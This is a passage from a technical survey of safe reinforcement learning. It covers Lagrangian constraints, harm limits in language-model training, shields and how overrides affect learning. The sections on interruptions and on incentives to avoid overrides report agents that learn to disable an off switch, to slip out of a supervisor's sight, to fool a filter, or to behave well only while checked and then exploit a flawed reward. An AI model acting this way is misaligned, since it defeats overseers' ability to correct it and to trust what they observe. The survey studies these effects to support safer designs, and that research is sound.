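| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Lagrangian met the limit almost twice as often as a fixed penalty, but it seldom earned the highest reward. PPO-Sauté came from research on limits that hold with probability one, yet it usually failed to meet even a limit on average harm, so a stricter formulation does not guarantee a safer agent in practice.

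The safety results are more reliable than the reward rankings. Changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three methods on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. The cost of most Lagrangian variants, however, stayed near the limit across settings. The limit was also easy to meet on some tasks, since even ordinary PPO met it on two of the eight easiest task levels.

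A method that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it earlier. Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest levels, and P3O, which learned fastest on average, also had the most violations on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit, P3O's cost during training exceeded the cost limit by more than 100% on average. Every method except FOCOPS broke the cost limit during training on this task, but all four met it by the end. PPO-PID had fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either had any.

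The reward fell more steeply as the limit tightened. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the limit for PPO-Lagrangian from 25 to 15, the reward fell by more than it rose when they raised the limit from 25 to 35. The courier's reward, by contrast, changes at a constant rate as the limit changes, because the courier has only two routes.

A runtime enforcer can prevent violations during training without necessarily reducing the reward. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), enforcers that blocked few safe actions greatly reduced or eliminated training violations on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, and the agents performed at least as well as agents trained with constrained methods. However, someone has to build the enforcer before training starts.

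### Limits on harmful output from language models

Safe RLHF applies Lagrangian training to language models. One model learns from human judgements to score how helpful a response is, and another learns to score how harmful it is. Training maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harmfulness at or below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the formula, which has the same form as the courier's Lagrangian, but proposes returning to a fixed penalty.

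The limit applies to harm averaged over all prompts, which is a serious weakness for rare but dangerous requests. If the limit in effect allows harmful responses to 2% of prompts, and 1% of prompts ask how to make poisons, the model could respond harmfully to every poison request and still meet the limit.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) summarises several later methods that address other weaknesses. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of just the average. SafeDPO (2025) replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates its response.

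The alternation between policies matters here too, because developers release the model from the end of training, not an average over many rounds. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that standard theory does not cover this final model, and changes the updates of both the model and the multiplier so that training converges.

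Another problem comes from GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models. It generates a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the responses are equally helpful and differ only in their harm c. If the trainer first combines helpfulness and harm into a single score, the result is

−λ(c − mean of c) / (λ · standard deviation of c) = −(c − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c)

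The multiplier cancels out, so raising it has no effect on these responses. Girgis and de Schaetzen (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, showed that with several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes the relative weight of the reward and the other constraints. They standardise each score separately before applying the multipliers, which improved compliance in a grid world, a driving benchmark and mathematical reasoning. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same order for robots controlled by models that process images and language.

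The multiplier also depends on an accurate measure of harm. If the limit is 5% and the scoring model overlooks harm in 3% of responses, training can settle at a true rate of 8%. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found both problems when training models that process images and text. It corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled responses and kept the multiplier out of the standardisation. On prompts outside the training set, the rate of harmful responses fell from 8.9% with standard GRPO to 4.8%.

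## How overrides change what an agent learns

An enforcer can prevent accidents during training only if it is on while the agent learns. Whenever it replaces the agent's proposed action with another, the training program needs a rule for which action to credit with the reward.

### Crediting the proposal or the executed action

Suppose an absolute shield is active throughout the courier's training. The courier proposes the short route, the shield sends it the long way, and the trip earns 6. If the program credits the proposal, both routes end up with an estimated value of 6, and the courier has no reason to favour either. If the program credits the executed action, the long route gets 6, and the short route keeps its initial estimate because the courier never takes it. The program can also credit the proposal but subtract 1 for the override. Proposing the short route is then worth 5, so the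 courier learns to propose the long one.

The differences matter once the designer removes the shield:

| What the program records | Estimate for short route | Estimate for long route | Behaviour without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 6 | 6 | Either route, crash rate up to 5% |
| Executed action, estimates start at 0 | 0 | 6 | Long route, no crashes |
| Executed action, estimates start at 10 | 10 | 6 | Short route, 5% crash rate |
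| Proposal, minus 1 for the override | 5 | 6 | Long route, no crashes |

Designers often choose high starting estimates so that an agent tries every action at least once. But here the courier proposes the short route on every trip, the shield overrides it every time, and the estimate of 10 never changes.

The table applies to a courier that stops learning when the shield comes off. If the courier keeps learning and ever tries the short route, it will find that the route earns an average reward of 9.5 and switch to it. No bookkeeping method prevents this, because the reward still counts a crash only as a lost fee. From the subtracted point, the courier learned that a certain proposal triggers an override, which is no longer true without the shield.

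Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action with its reward. They consider either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the same reward, and conclude that the shield has to stay on in both cases. Punishment does not guarantee that the final policy will never propose a forbidden action, and with equal rewards an optimal policy is likely to include such proposals. If the agent submits a ranking of actions and the shield rejects several, the agent can update all of them after a single step.

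*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the executed action, because otherwise the link between an action and its reward breaks when the enforcer replaces the agent's choice. On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, do not allow this. They learn from the current policy's own choices, making each more or less likely depending on how well it turned out, so the program has to store the action the agent proposed, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) explains. Off-policy algorithms, such as Q-learning, can also learn from actions that something else chose, so the program can store either action. Storing the executed one amounts to treating the enforcer as an expert to learn from.

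An agent that learns its own model of the environment needs to record both the action it proposed and the action that was executed. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores the proposed action to train the policy and the executed action to train the model. The model has to predict the effects of actions, and a rejected proposal has none because it is never executed.

### Interruptions as a change of policy

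The theory of learning under overrides began with human operators interrupting agents. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, someone shuts it down and carries it inside. Going outside therefore often earns nothing, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although nobody intended to change its task. A more capable agent might learn to disable its shutdown button.

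Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, and not as something that happens in its environment. In state s, the agent acts according to

θ · I(s) · π_int + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_int is the one it follows when interrupted, for example "stop moving". I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

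Their counterexample is an agent in one of two rooms. Staying in room 1 earns 0.9 per step. Going to room 2 earns 1 per step, but an operator interrupts the agent there at least half the time and forces an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Going to room 2 is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 with them. A safely interruptible agent therefore learns to go to room 2, while an agent that takes the interruptions into account learns to stay in room 1.

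### Which methods ignore overrides

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this idea to other kinds of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual model:

P_A(a | π, s)

Overrides can be modelled by the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an enforcer, this probability equals π(a | s). Masking sets it to zero for forbidden actions and scales it up by the same factor for the others. The probability may depend on the whole policy, so the model also covers a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act. It also covers worn-out motors that carry out commands incorrectly.

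In an ordinary Markov decision process, several ways of defining the learning goal lead to the same best policy. Langlois and Everitt showed that they can lead to different policies when something modifies the agent's actions.

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After executing a, receiving the reward r and arriving in s′, it moves the estimate towards

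r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over all actions a′. The reward and the new state come from the executed action, and the maximum includes actions that the enforcer would block. P_A does not appear anywhere. The equation that the final estimates satisfy is therefore the same as without an enforcer, and since it has only one solution, the estimates are the same too. In the example with two rooms, Q-learning values going to room 2 at 2.

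Sarsa, another standard algorithm, replaces the maximum with the estimate for one particular next action:

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Without an enforcer, a′ is the action the agent takes next. An enforcer may replace that action, so a′ can be defined in two ways. Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's own policy, even if the enforcer then carries out a different action. P_A again drops out, and the method learns the same policy as Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed this version for interruptions under the name Safe Sarsa. Empirical Sarsa uses the action the enforcer carries out, so its estimates include the reward lost to future overrides. In the example, it learns to stay in room 1.

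Some methods skip these estimates and maximise reward directly. Evolution strategies, for instance, try many variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward. Overrides affect that total, so these methods adapt to them fully.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an earlier set of test environments, attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns on-policy and still ignores overrides. The paper also lists policy-gradient methods among those that do not ignore overrides, although a simple modification sometimes fixes this. PPO and GRPO are policy-gradient methods, so an agent trained with either while an enforcer is switched on will probably adapt to the enforcer.

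### Incentives to avoid overrides

A method that adapts to overrides can favour policies that avoid them, and Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives. With an adversarial state incentive, training favours policies that steer towards situations where overrides are rarer or reduce reward less, for instance by moving out of a supervisor's sight or disabling an off switch. With an adversarial policy incentive, training favours policies that avoid triggering the enforcer at the current step. This can be harmless, as when the courier proposes the long route, but the policy may also only look acceptable to the enforcer. They cite a 2018 experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter.

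One experiment tested four algorithms on a small problem with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting the flaw earns 1 more in each case. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3.

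| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

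Each algorithm behaved the same way in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa ignored the supervisor, who stopped them every time they reached reality. Empirical Sarsa has the state incentive but not the policy incentive, so it retreated to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies have both incentives, and they found a policy that behaves well during the check and exploits the flaw in the reward afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their failures show the supervisor that the reward is wrong.

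Ignoring overrides can also be a disadvantage. In one of the gridworlds, the agent can press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting it. In another, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky but did not press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did the opposite. The algorithms treat drunkenness and supervision alike because in both cases the executed action differs from the chosen one.

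The designer can separate the two cases by choosing which action the program records. If it records the action the agent chose before the whisky altered it, the randomness becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle. If it records the executed action for interruptions, Q-learning still ignores the button. Recording the chosen action works only if the change depends solely on the state and the policy's choice in that state. It would not work for the supervisor in the simulation problem, whose decision in the real world depends on what the policy would do elsewhere.

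### When the enforcer never lets an action through

The proof that overrides do not change what Q-learning learns requires every action to take effect in every state infinitely often. An absolute shield breaks this condition, so the estimates may not converge. Random exploration does not help, because the shield blocks the short route every time the courier proposes it. The courier's estimate for that route therefore stays at its starting value, as in the table above. A neural network would instead extrapolate from the actions that were taken, and nothing in the training data would correct a wrong estimate.

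Orseau and Armstrong included θ in their formula for this reason. An interruption must sometimes fail to take effect, but the chance of failure may shrink towards zero as training continues. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the same method for several agents that learn together.

Under one of the schedules that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, the chance of failure after n visits to a state falls as 1/√n. If the courier proposed the short route on every trip, this enforcer would let through about 2,000 of the first million proposals, causing about 100 crashes. The number of crashes would keep growing as long as training continued. A designer can tolerate this if an interruption only prevents inconvenience, as with the robot in the rain, but not if it prevents a disaster.

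Suppose the courier has learned that the short route is worth 9.5, perhaps from trips before anyone installed the shield. Q-learning that credits only executed actions will propose the short route forever. This is harmless if the shield replaces it with the long route. But if the shield keeps the courier at the depot, the courier earns nothing and never learns that a different proposal would help. A program that credits the proposal would record a 0 for the short route, and the courier would soon switch to the long one. The ranking that Alshiekh and colleagues suggest also solves the problem, since the shield would reject the short route and accept the long one.

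Whether an agent should ignore overrides depends on how long they will last. If a person intervenes only during training, the agent should learn as if that person were absent. A permanent shield is part of the agent's environment, so the agent does better by learning from its overrides.

### What learning under a fixed shield converges to

With a permanent shield, the designer can credit proposals and treat the shield as part of the environment. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that this costs nothing in the long run, compared with the best policy that never breaks the rule. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the enforcer carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The agent then learns in a filtered environment, with transition probabilities P(s, φ(s, a), s′) and rewards r(s, φ(s, a)). The argument has three steps:

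1. The filtered environment is an ordinary Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on such processes in general also converges here.
2. The enforcer leaves a safe policy unchanged, so the policy earns the same return with or without it. The best return in the filtered environment is therefore at least as high as that of the best safe policy.
3. The enforcer makes every policy safe, so no policy in the filtered environment can earn more than the best safe policy.

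The agent must start in the safe set, and neither the environment nor the enforcer may change during training. The enforcer must block only actions that could take the agent out of the largest possible safe set. If it blocks more, the same reasoning shows that the agent converges to the best policy among those the enforcer permits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also requires corrections to stay fixed over time for convergence. A shield that updates its list of permitted actions between runs does not meet this condition until the list stops changing.

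A shield with memory can respond differently to the same action in what looks to the agent like the same state. In the hot-water tank, for example, the shield tracks how long the valve has been open, so an agent that observes only the water level could not tell why the same "close" command has different results. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the agent can receive the shield's internal state as an extra input.

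For the courier, the theorem guarantees 6 per trip, the most it can earn without risking a crash. The courier may still propose the short route, because a policy that does so on every trip is also optimal in the filtered environment. The guarantee applies to the policy and the enforcer together, not to the policy alone. An agent depends on its enforcer if it is safe or successful only while the enforcer stays on. The next section describes experiments that measure this dependence.

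The theorem also does not cover how fast the agent learns. In the paper's experiments with a simulated car, a filter with a valid safety guarantee sped up learning considerably on a task that rewarded driving fast and close to a circle inside a walled area. It helped less on a task where the car had to reach a goal. This is probably because fast driving often leads towards the wall, so the filter prevented many useless attempts, while the shortest path to the goal was often safe anyway.

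### Many proposals, one executed action

Agents with continuous actions face a practical problem that this theory leaves out. Suppose projection again limits a vehicle's steering angle to 8 degrees. The best angle is 5 degrees, and the reward is minus the squared distance from it. If the policy proposes 20 degrees, the vehicle steers at 8 and the reward is −(8 − 5)² = −9. Proposals of 19 and 21 degrees also earn −9, so the agent cannot tell from small changes to its proposal that it should steer less.

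An override can replace several different unsafe actions with the same permitted one, so the agent sees the same result for each. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When an action consists of several control signals, the agent loses information only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the permitted set, and can still learn from changes along the boundary. It loses more at a corner, where several limits apply at once.

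Replacing forbidden actions with a fixed fallback has a similar effect, since the agent takes the same action whichever forbidden one the policy proposes. Masking avoids the problem because the policy can choose only from allowed actions.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If u is the proposal and u_safe the executed action, the agent receives

r − w · ‖u − u_safe‖²

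where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 1, a proposal of 20 degrees earns −9 − 12² = −153 and a proposal of 19 earns −9 − 11² = −130, so the agent learns to propose smaller angles. Near the limit, random variation also produces some proposals below 8 degrees. These earn more than −9, and the agent can follow the improvement down to 5. A constant penalty for each override would not provide this gradual guidance, because proposals of 19 and 20 degrees would cost the same.

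*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a penalty equal to the distance between the proposed action and the permitted set, instead of the square of that distance. The incentive to move towards the set therefore stays equally strong up to the boundary, while with a squared penalty it weakens as the proposed action gets close.

In principle, neither penalty lowers the best achievable reward, because a policy that proposes 8 degrees gets the same result as one that proposes 20, without the penalty. But a policy whose actions vary randomly incurs penalties whenever it operates close to the limit, so a heavy penalty may push it further inside the permitted set than the task requires.

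### Enforcer in the environment or in the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with projection. Both use an actor-critic method, which trains two neural networks together, a critic and a policy. The critic predicts the return of an action, and training shifts the policy's actions in the direction that raises the predicted return.

The designer can treat the enforcer as part of the environment, so that the critic learns the value of the actions the agent proposes. All proposals beyond the limit have the same result, so a critic that has learned perfectly predicts the same value for each of them, and the policy has no gradient to follow there.

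Alternatively, the designer can make the projection the last layer of the policy network. The critic then evaluates only permitted actions, and the program calculates how a change in the proposal would affect the executed action. In the steering example, the executed angle is min(u, 8). Its slope is 1 below 8 degrees and 0 above, so the policy again gets no signal when it proposes 20 degrees.

The information is missing either way, but a critic always has some error, which can leave enough slope for the policy to escape the flat region. The projection's slope is exactly zero, so the policy cannot escape in this way.

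Markgraf and colleagues proved that both treatments have the same best achievable return. Even the individual training updates are identical for algorithms whose policies choose actions at random and whose critics evaluate only states, because the action the program records doesn't affect the critic. The treatments differ for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

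When the projection is inside the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing gradient. Researchers therefore add the squared correction to the policy's training loss. This term covers only the current step, and it pulls proposals to the boundary of the permitted set but no further. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts all future corrections from the original proposal. In their illustrations, this moved the policy into the interior of the permitted set.

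They tested these methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns for TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. Higher (less negative) values are better. For each remedy, the table shows the best result among four penalty weights.

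| Training method | Pendulum | Quadrotor | Obstacles | Building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| The same, with penalty in the reward | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Enforcer in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| The same, with extra loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| The same, with second critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

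Without a remedy, putting the enforcer in the policy was clearly worse on three of the four tasks, and several training runs did not converge. Both remedies designed for this arrangement improved results on every task, and at least one of them always matched or beat the penalised version with the enforcer in the environment. However, picking the best of four weights makes all the remedies look better, and the results varied widely between runs.

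Training with the enforcer in the policy took 3.6 to 12.5 times as long, because the program must compute the gradient of the projection at every update. The increase was smallest on the obstacle task, where the projection is simplest. A designer who wants a dependable starting point that needs less computation would therefore leave the enforcer in the environment.

Penalizing overrides in the reward had mixed results. On the quadrotor task, a penalty weight of 2 cut overrides per episode from 194 to 46 and also raised the return. In the building, a weight of 1 eliminated overrides but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so an agent can learn to avoid the enforcer while getting worse at its task.

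With A2C, an algorithm that learns stochastic policies, the penalty ranged from very helpful to harmful. On the pendulum task, a weight of 0.5 reduced overrides from 170 per episode to fewer than one and improved the return from −177 to −25, while a weight of 2 improved the return only to −156. On the obstacle task, every weight lowered the return, and weights of 1 and 2 increased overrides from 57 per episode to 100.

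Staying safe helps performance more on some of the tasks than on others. For the pendulum and quadrotor, the permitted states surround the position the agent should hold, so moving away from the boundary also helps with the task. On the obstacle task, the shortest path runs right past the obstacles, and the best permitted action usually lies on the boundary. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that penalising overrides improved training, but its experiments also used a pendulum and a quadrotor, where a penalty is most likely to help.

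## Experiments on agents trained with an enforcer

The direct way to measure an agent's dependence on an enforcer is to train it with the enforcer, then test it with the enforcer on and off. Hamilton and colleagues did this on a large scale, and many of their agents broke the rule constantly when the enforcer was off. Agents trained without an enforcer, and only penalized for breaking the rule, almost never broke it. But in other experiments, an enforcer made agents learn much faster. An enforcer's effect depends mainly on how rare success is, how much the rule forbids, when the enforcer steps in, and whether it stays on after training.

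### The 880-agent study

Hamilton and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the simplest, the agent keeps a pendulum within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of upright for 200 steps. In the other two, it steers a spacecraft towards another from 100 to 150 metres away, in two or three dimensions. Docking succeeds if the craft comes within 20 metres at a relative speed below 0.2 metres per second, and any faster counts as a crash. The main safety rule is a speed limit that tightens on approach, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

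For docking there were four enforcers: a simplex filter and a minimal-correction (active set-invariance) filter, each in the explicit and implicit versions described earlier. The pendulum had only an implicit simplex filter. The researchers compared five ways of training:

- no enforcer and no penalty
- no enforcer, but a penalty for breaking the rule
- an enforcer and no penalty
- an enforcer and a penalty for each override
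- an enforcer, with the executed action recorded in place of the proposed one

The pendulum experiments left out the second of these. Each combination ran with two algorithms, PPO and SAC. SAC is an off-policy method that also rewards the agent for varied behaviour. Ten random seeds for each of the 88 combinations gave 880 agents, each tested in 100 runs after training.

SAC agents docked in at most 11% of runs under any combination, probably in part because the reward values were chosen for PPO. The table therefore covers only PPO. It gives the share of test runs that ended in a successful docking, first with the enforcer on, then off. The first two columns of results are for agents trained without the enforcer.

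| Task and enforcer | Neither | Penalty only | Enforcer only | Enforcer and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit simplex | 0.60 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| 2D, implicit simplex | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.34 | 0.73 / 0.46 |
| 2D, explicit minimal correction | 0.61 / 0.37 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.23 | 0.93 / 0.80 |
| 2D, implicit minimal correction | 0.49 / 0.20 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.77 |
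| 3D, explicit simplex | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.55 | 0.94 / 0.93 |
| 3D, implicit simplex | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.89 / 0.92 |
| 3D, explicit minimal correction | 0.44 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.89 / 0.89 |
| 3D, implicit minimal correction | 0.03 / 0.26 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |

Agents depended on the filter most in 2D docking. Unpunished agents trained with an implicit simplex filter docked in 92% of runs with the filter and 34% without it, and removing the filter caused even larger drops for agents trained with either of the two minimal-correction filters. These figures are averages over ten agents, some of which docked well without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the random seed determines whether a particular agent becomes dependent.

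An agent can break the speed rule all the way and still dock, so the docking rate is an incomplete measure of safety. With the explicit simplex filter in 2D, success hardly changed when the filter was turned off (85% against 83%), but the agents broke the speed rule on an average of 155 of the 230 steps in a run. Across all eight rows, agents trained only with an enforcer broke the rule on 90 to 155 steps per run without it, compared with 126 to 175 for agents with no safety training.

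Penalty-only agents broke the speed rule on about one step per run in every row. This consistency is a good reason to rank the plain penalty first, as Hamilton and colleagues do. When tested without the enforcer, agents trained with both the enforcer and the penalty docked more often than penalty-only agents in six of the eight rows, though sometimes only slightly, and did badly in the other two. In three of the four 2D rows, they also broke the speed rule on about 150 steps per run without the enforcer.

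The small penalty for overrides may explain why punished agents in that study still depended on the enforcer. Each override reduced the reward by 0.001 points, while each step above the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1. With the implicit simplex filter in 2D, punished agents triggered about 108 overrides per run, which lowered a return of about 1.8 by only about 0.1. Hamilton and colleagues left larger penalties for future work.

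On the pendulum, PPO agents scored about 988 out of a possible 1,000 with or without the enforcer, whether or not they had been penalized for overrides, but the task was easy enough that agents with no safety training scored the same. The exception was PPO agents trained the fifth way, with the executed action in their records. They scored 851 with the enforcer and 307 without it, lasting only 65 steps on average without it. In docking, this method never got PPO agents above 3%. The problem did not occur with SAC agents on the pendulum, which fits the earlier point that on-policy algorithms need to learn from their own choices.

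### How far the ranking holds

Hamilton and colleagues judged each training method by how well its agents performed without an enforcer. That test suits designers who plan to remove the enforcer, but many plan to keep it. When tested with the enforcer on, agents trained with only the enforcer docked in 85–96% of 2D runs, compared with 67–91% for agents trained with only the penalty. In 3D, the penalty-only agents docked more often, so keeping the enforcer on does not make the penalty unnecessary.

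The differences between columns are also less certain than they look. Penalty-only agents were trained without an enforcer, so their four 2D rows should be repeats of the same experiment. But their docking rates without the enforcer range from 68% to 93%, even though each is an average over ten agents. A gap of ten or twenty points between two ways of training could easily be noise. The drop from 92% to 34% is more reliable because it compares the same agents with and without their enforcer.

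The enforcers also did not always hold the speed limit exactly. In 2D docking with the enforcer on, enforcer-only agents had average returns between −17 and −23 for three of the four enforcers, although most of them docked. Under the reward formula, only steps above the limit can produce returns that low, so the craft apparently travelled slightly too fast for much of the run. With the fourth enforcer, the implicit simplex filter, the average return was about 2.

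### Early and late intervention

A simplex filter intervenes only at the last moment, while a minimal-correction filter adjusts the craft's course earlier. In the docking tasks, Hamilton and colleagues found that agents trained with minimal corrections generally had their first successes sooner, but those trained with the explicit simplex filter performed best once the filter was removed. They suggest that late intervention lets the agent explore more freely and collect more varied experience, while constant small corrections keep producing similar data.

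The number of overrides supports this explanation. In 2D docking, penalty-only agents triggered the explicit simplex filter about once per run, which is about how often they broke the speed rule without a filter. The explicit minimal-correction filter overrode penalty-only agents 135 times per run. An agent trained with such a filter is corrected on a large share of its steps, so it has little opportunity to learn what would happen without it. Even when penalized for overrides, agents trained with this filter received about 199 corrections in a run of 512 steps.

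The timing of interventions cannot fully explain how dependent agents become. The implicit simplex filter also intervenes late, yet it left 2D agents strongly dependent on it and 3D agents hardly dependent at all when they had been penalized for overrides.

### Faster learning where success is rare

Suppose a robot earns a reward only at a goal ten steps away. While it still moves at random, each step has a 20% chance of a crash that ends the run. The robot survives ten steps in only about 11% of its runs (0.8¹⁰), and it learns nothing about the goal from most of the others. A shield that prevents the crashes gives the robot many more chances to find the goal by accident.

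Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, studied six grid tasks in which the agent cannot see the full state. In one, the agent crosses a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. Moving at random, it hit a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it reached the exit by random moves after about 47 steps on average. The shielded agent therefore began to collect rewards almost at once and learned much faster.

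A penalty without a shield can discourage an agent from trying to reach its goal. In another task, the agent gains 1,000 points for reaching the opposite corner and loses 1,000 if a patrolling robot catches it, plus 1 point per step. Unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner the patrols never visit and scored −100, while the best possible score was 991.

A shield helps little when something other than accidents keeps the agent from succeeding. In a third task, the agent has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The shield seldom restricted the agent's choices, and the collisions it prevented were very unlikely anyway. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1% of runs without the shield and 8% with it, so success stayed rare and training improved only slightly. Carr and colleagues point out that a shield does not steer an agent towards its reward.

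Giving agents extra reward for progress sped up early learning but could lower the final result, apparently because it encouraged unshielded agents to take risks. Adding a shield improved the results with or without the extra reward.

The original experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues follow a similar pattern:

| Task | Rule | Effect of the shield on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visiting regions of a grid in order | No crashes, and in one grid no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Usually faster |
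| Car driving clockwise around a block | No crashes into walls | Faster |
| Hot-water tank with an unknown energy cost | No overflow or dry tank, and a delay between valve switches | Much faster, same final policy |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not too early without divers | None |

The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield had no effect on the score, possibly because the submarine can score points whether or not it obeys the two rules about surfacing.

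Some of the robot's speed-up came from extra learning updates rather than from avoiding danger. When the robot submitted a ranking of three actions, it could update its estimates for up to four actions after a single step. On the larger grid, only the robot that submitted rankings and received no penalty for rejected actions found the shortest path. Robots that submitted one action at a time or were penalized settled on longer paths. Penalizing overrides can therefore make an agent less dependent on the enforcer but worse at its task.

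In the first drone demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone has to deliver a package while a second drone may try to collide with it. The designers computed the shield on the assumption that the second drone always behaves in the worst possible way. This case is especially favourable to shielding because the hard part of the task is avoiding the second drone, and the shield handles all of that. Averaged over five runs, the shielded drone learned in a fraction of the time and never collided. The unshielded drone eventually reached a similar reward, after many collisions.

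### Rules that forbid too much

The second demonstration in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* is the one described earlier, in which a drone flies among buildings in gusty wind. With shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with the zero-risk shield or no shield. These two shields ruled out the most dangerous routes, which made the search easier, but left open a short path between the buildings. Stricter shields led to fewer collisions, so the higher reward came with some loss of safety.

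A shield can also prevent an agent from finishing in time. In one task used by Carr and colleagues, a rover with limited fuel moves an uncertain distance at each step. When the rover might soon be unable to get back to a charging station, the shield makes it turn round and recharge, so it may need several attempts before a series of lucky moves takes it to the goal. Runs of only 13 steps are too short for this, and the shielded rover never reaches the goal. An unshielded rover often does, by risking running out of fuel. The shielded rover's disadvantage fades in longer runs.

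The unshielded rover scores higher in the short runs only because the scoring allows it to break the rule, so a designer who cares about the rule would not prefer it. A time limit and a safety rule can be incompatible, and when they are, no amount of training under the shield will help.

The last row of the docking table is the most extreme example. In 3D, the implicit minimal-correction filter intervened on every step. Penalty-only agents docked in 80% of runs without the filter, breaking the speed rule on about one step per run, but docked in only 3% with it on. Agents trained with the filter did no better, and they never docked when it was off.

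### Unfair comparisons

Hamilton and colleagues are sceptical of many published claims that safe-learning methods outperform ordinary ones. When they tried to replicate earlier studies from the original source code, they found three ways in which the comparisons favoured the new method:

- The safe agents started from an easier range of positions than the ordinary agents.
- The ordinary agents had to carry on after accidents such as crashes, and therefore to learn how to recover from states that no real vehicle could recover from.
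- The researchers tuned the training settings for their own method and left the ordinary method at its defaults.

After correcting for these differences, Hamilton and colleagues found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They also object to results from a single random seed, because researchers can pick one that happens to give good results. They cite earlier work that recommends using at least five seeds.

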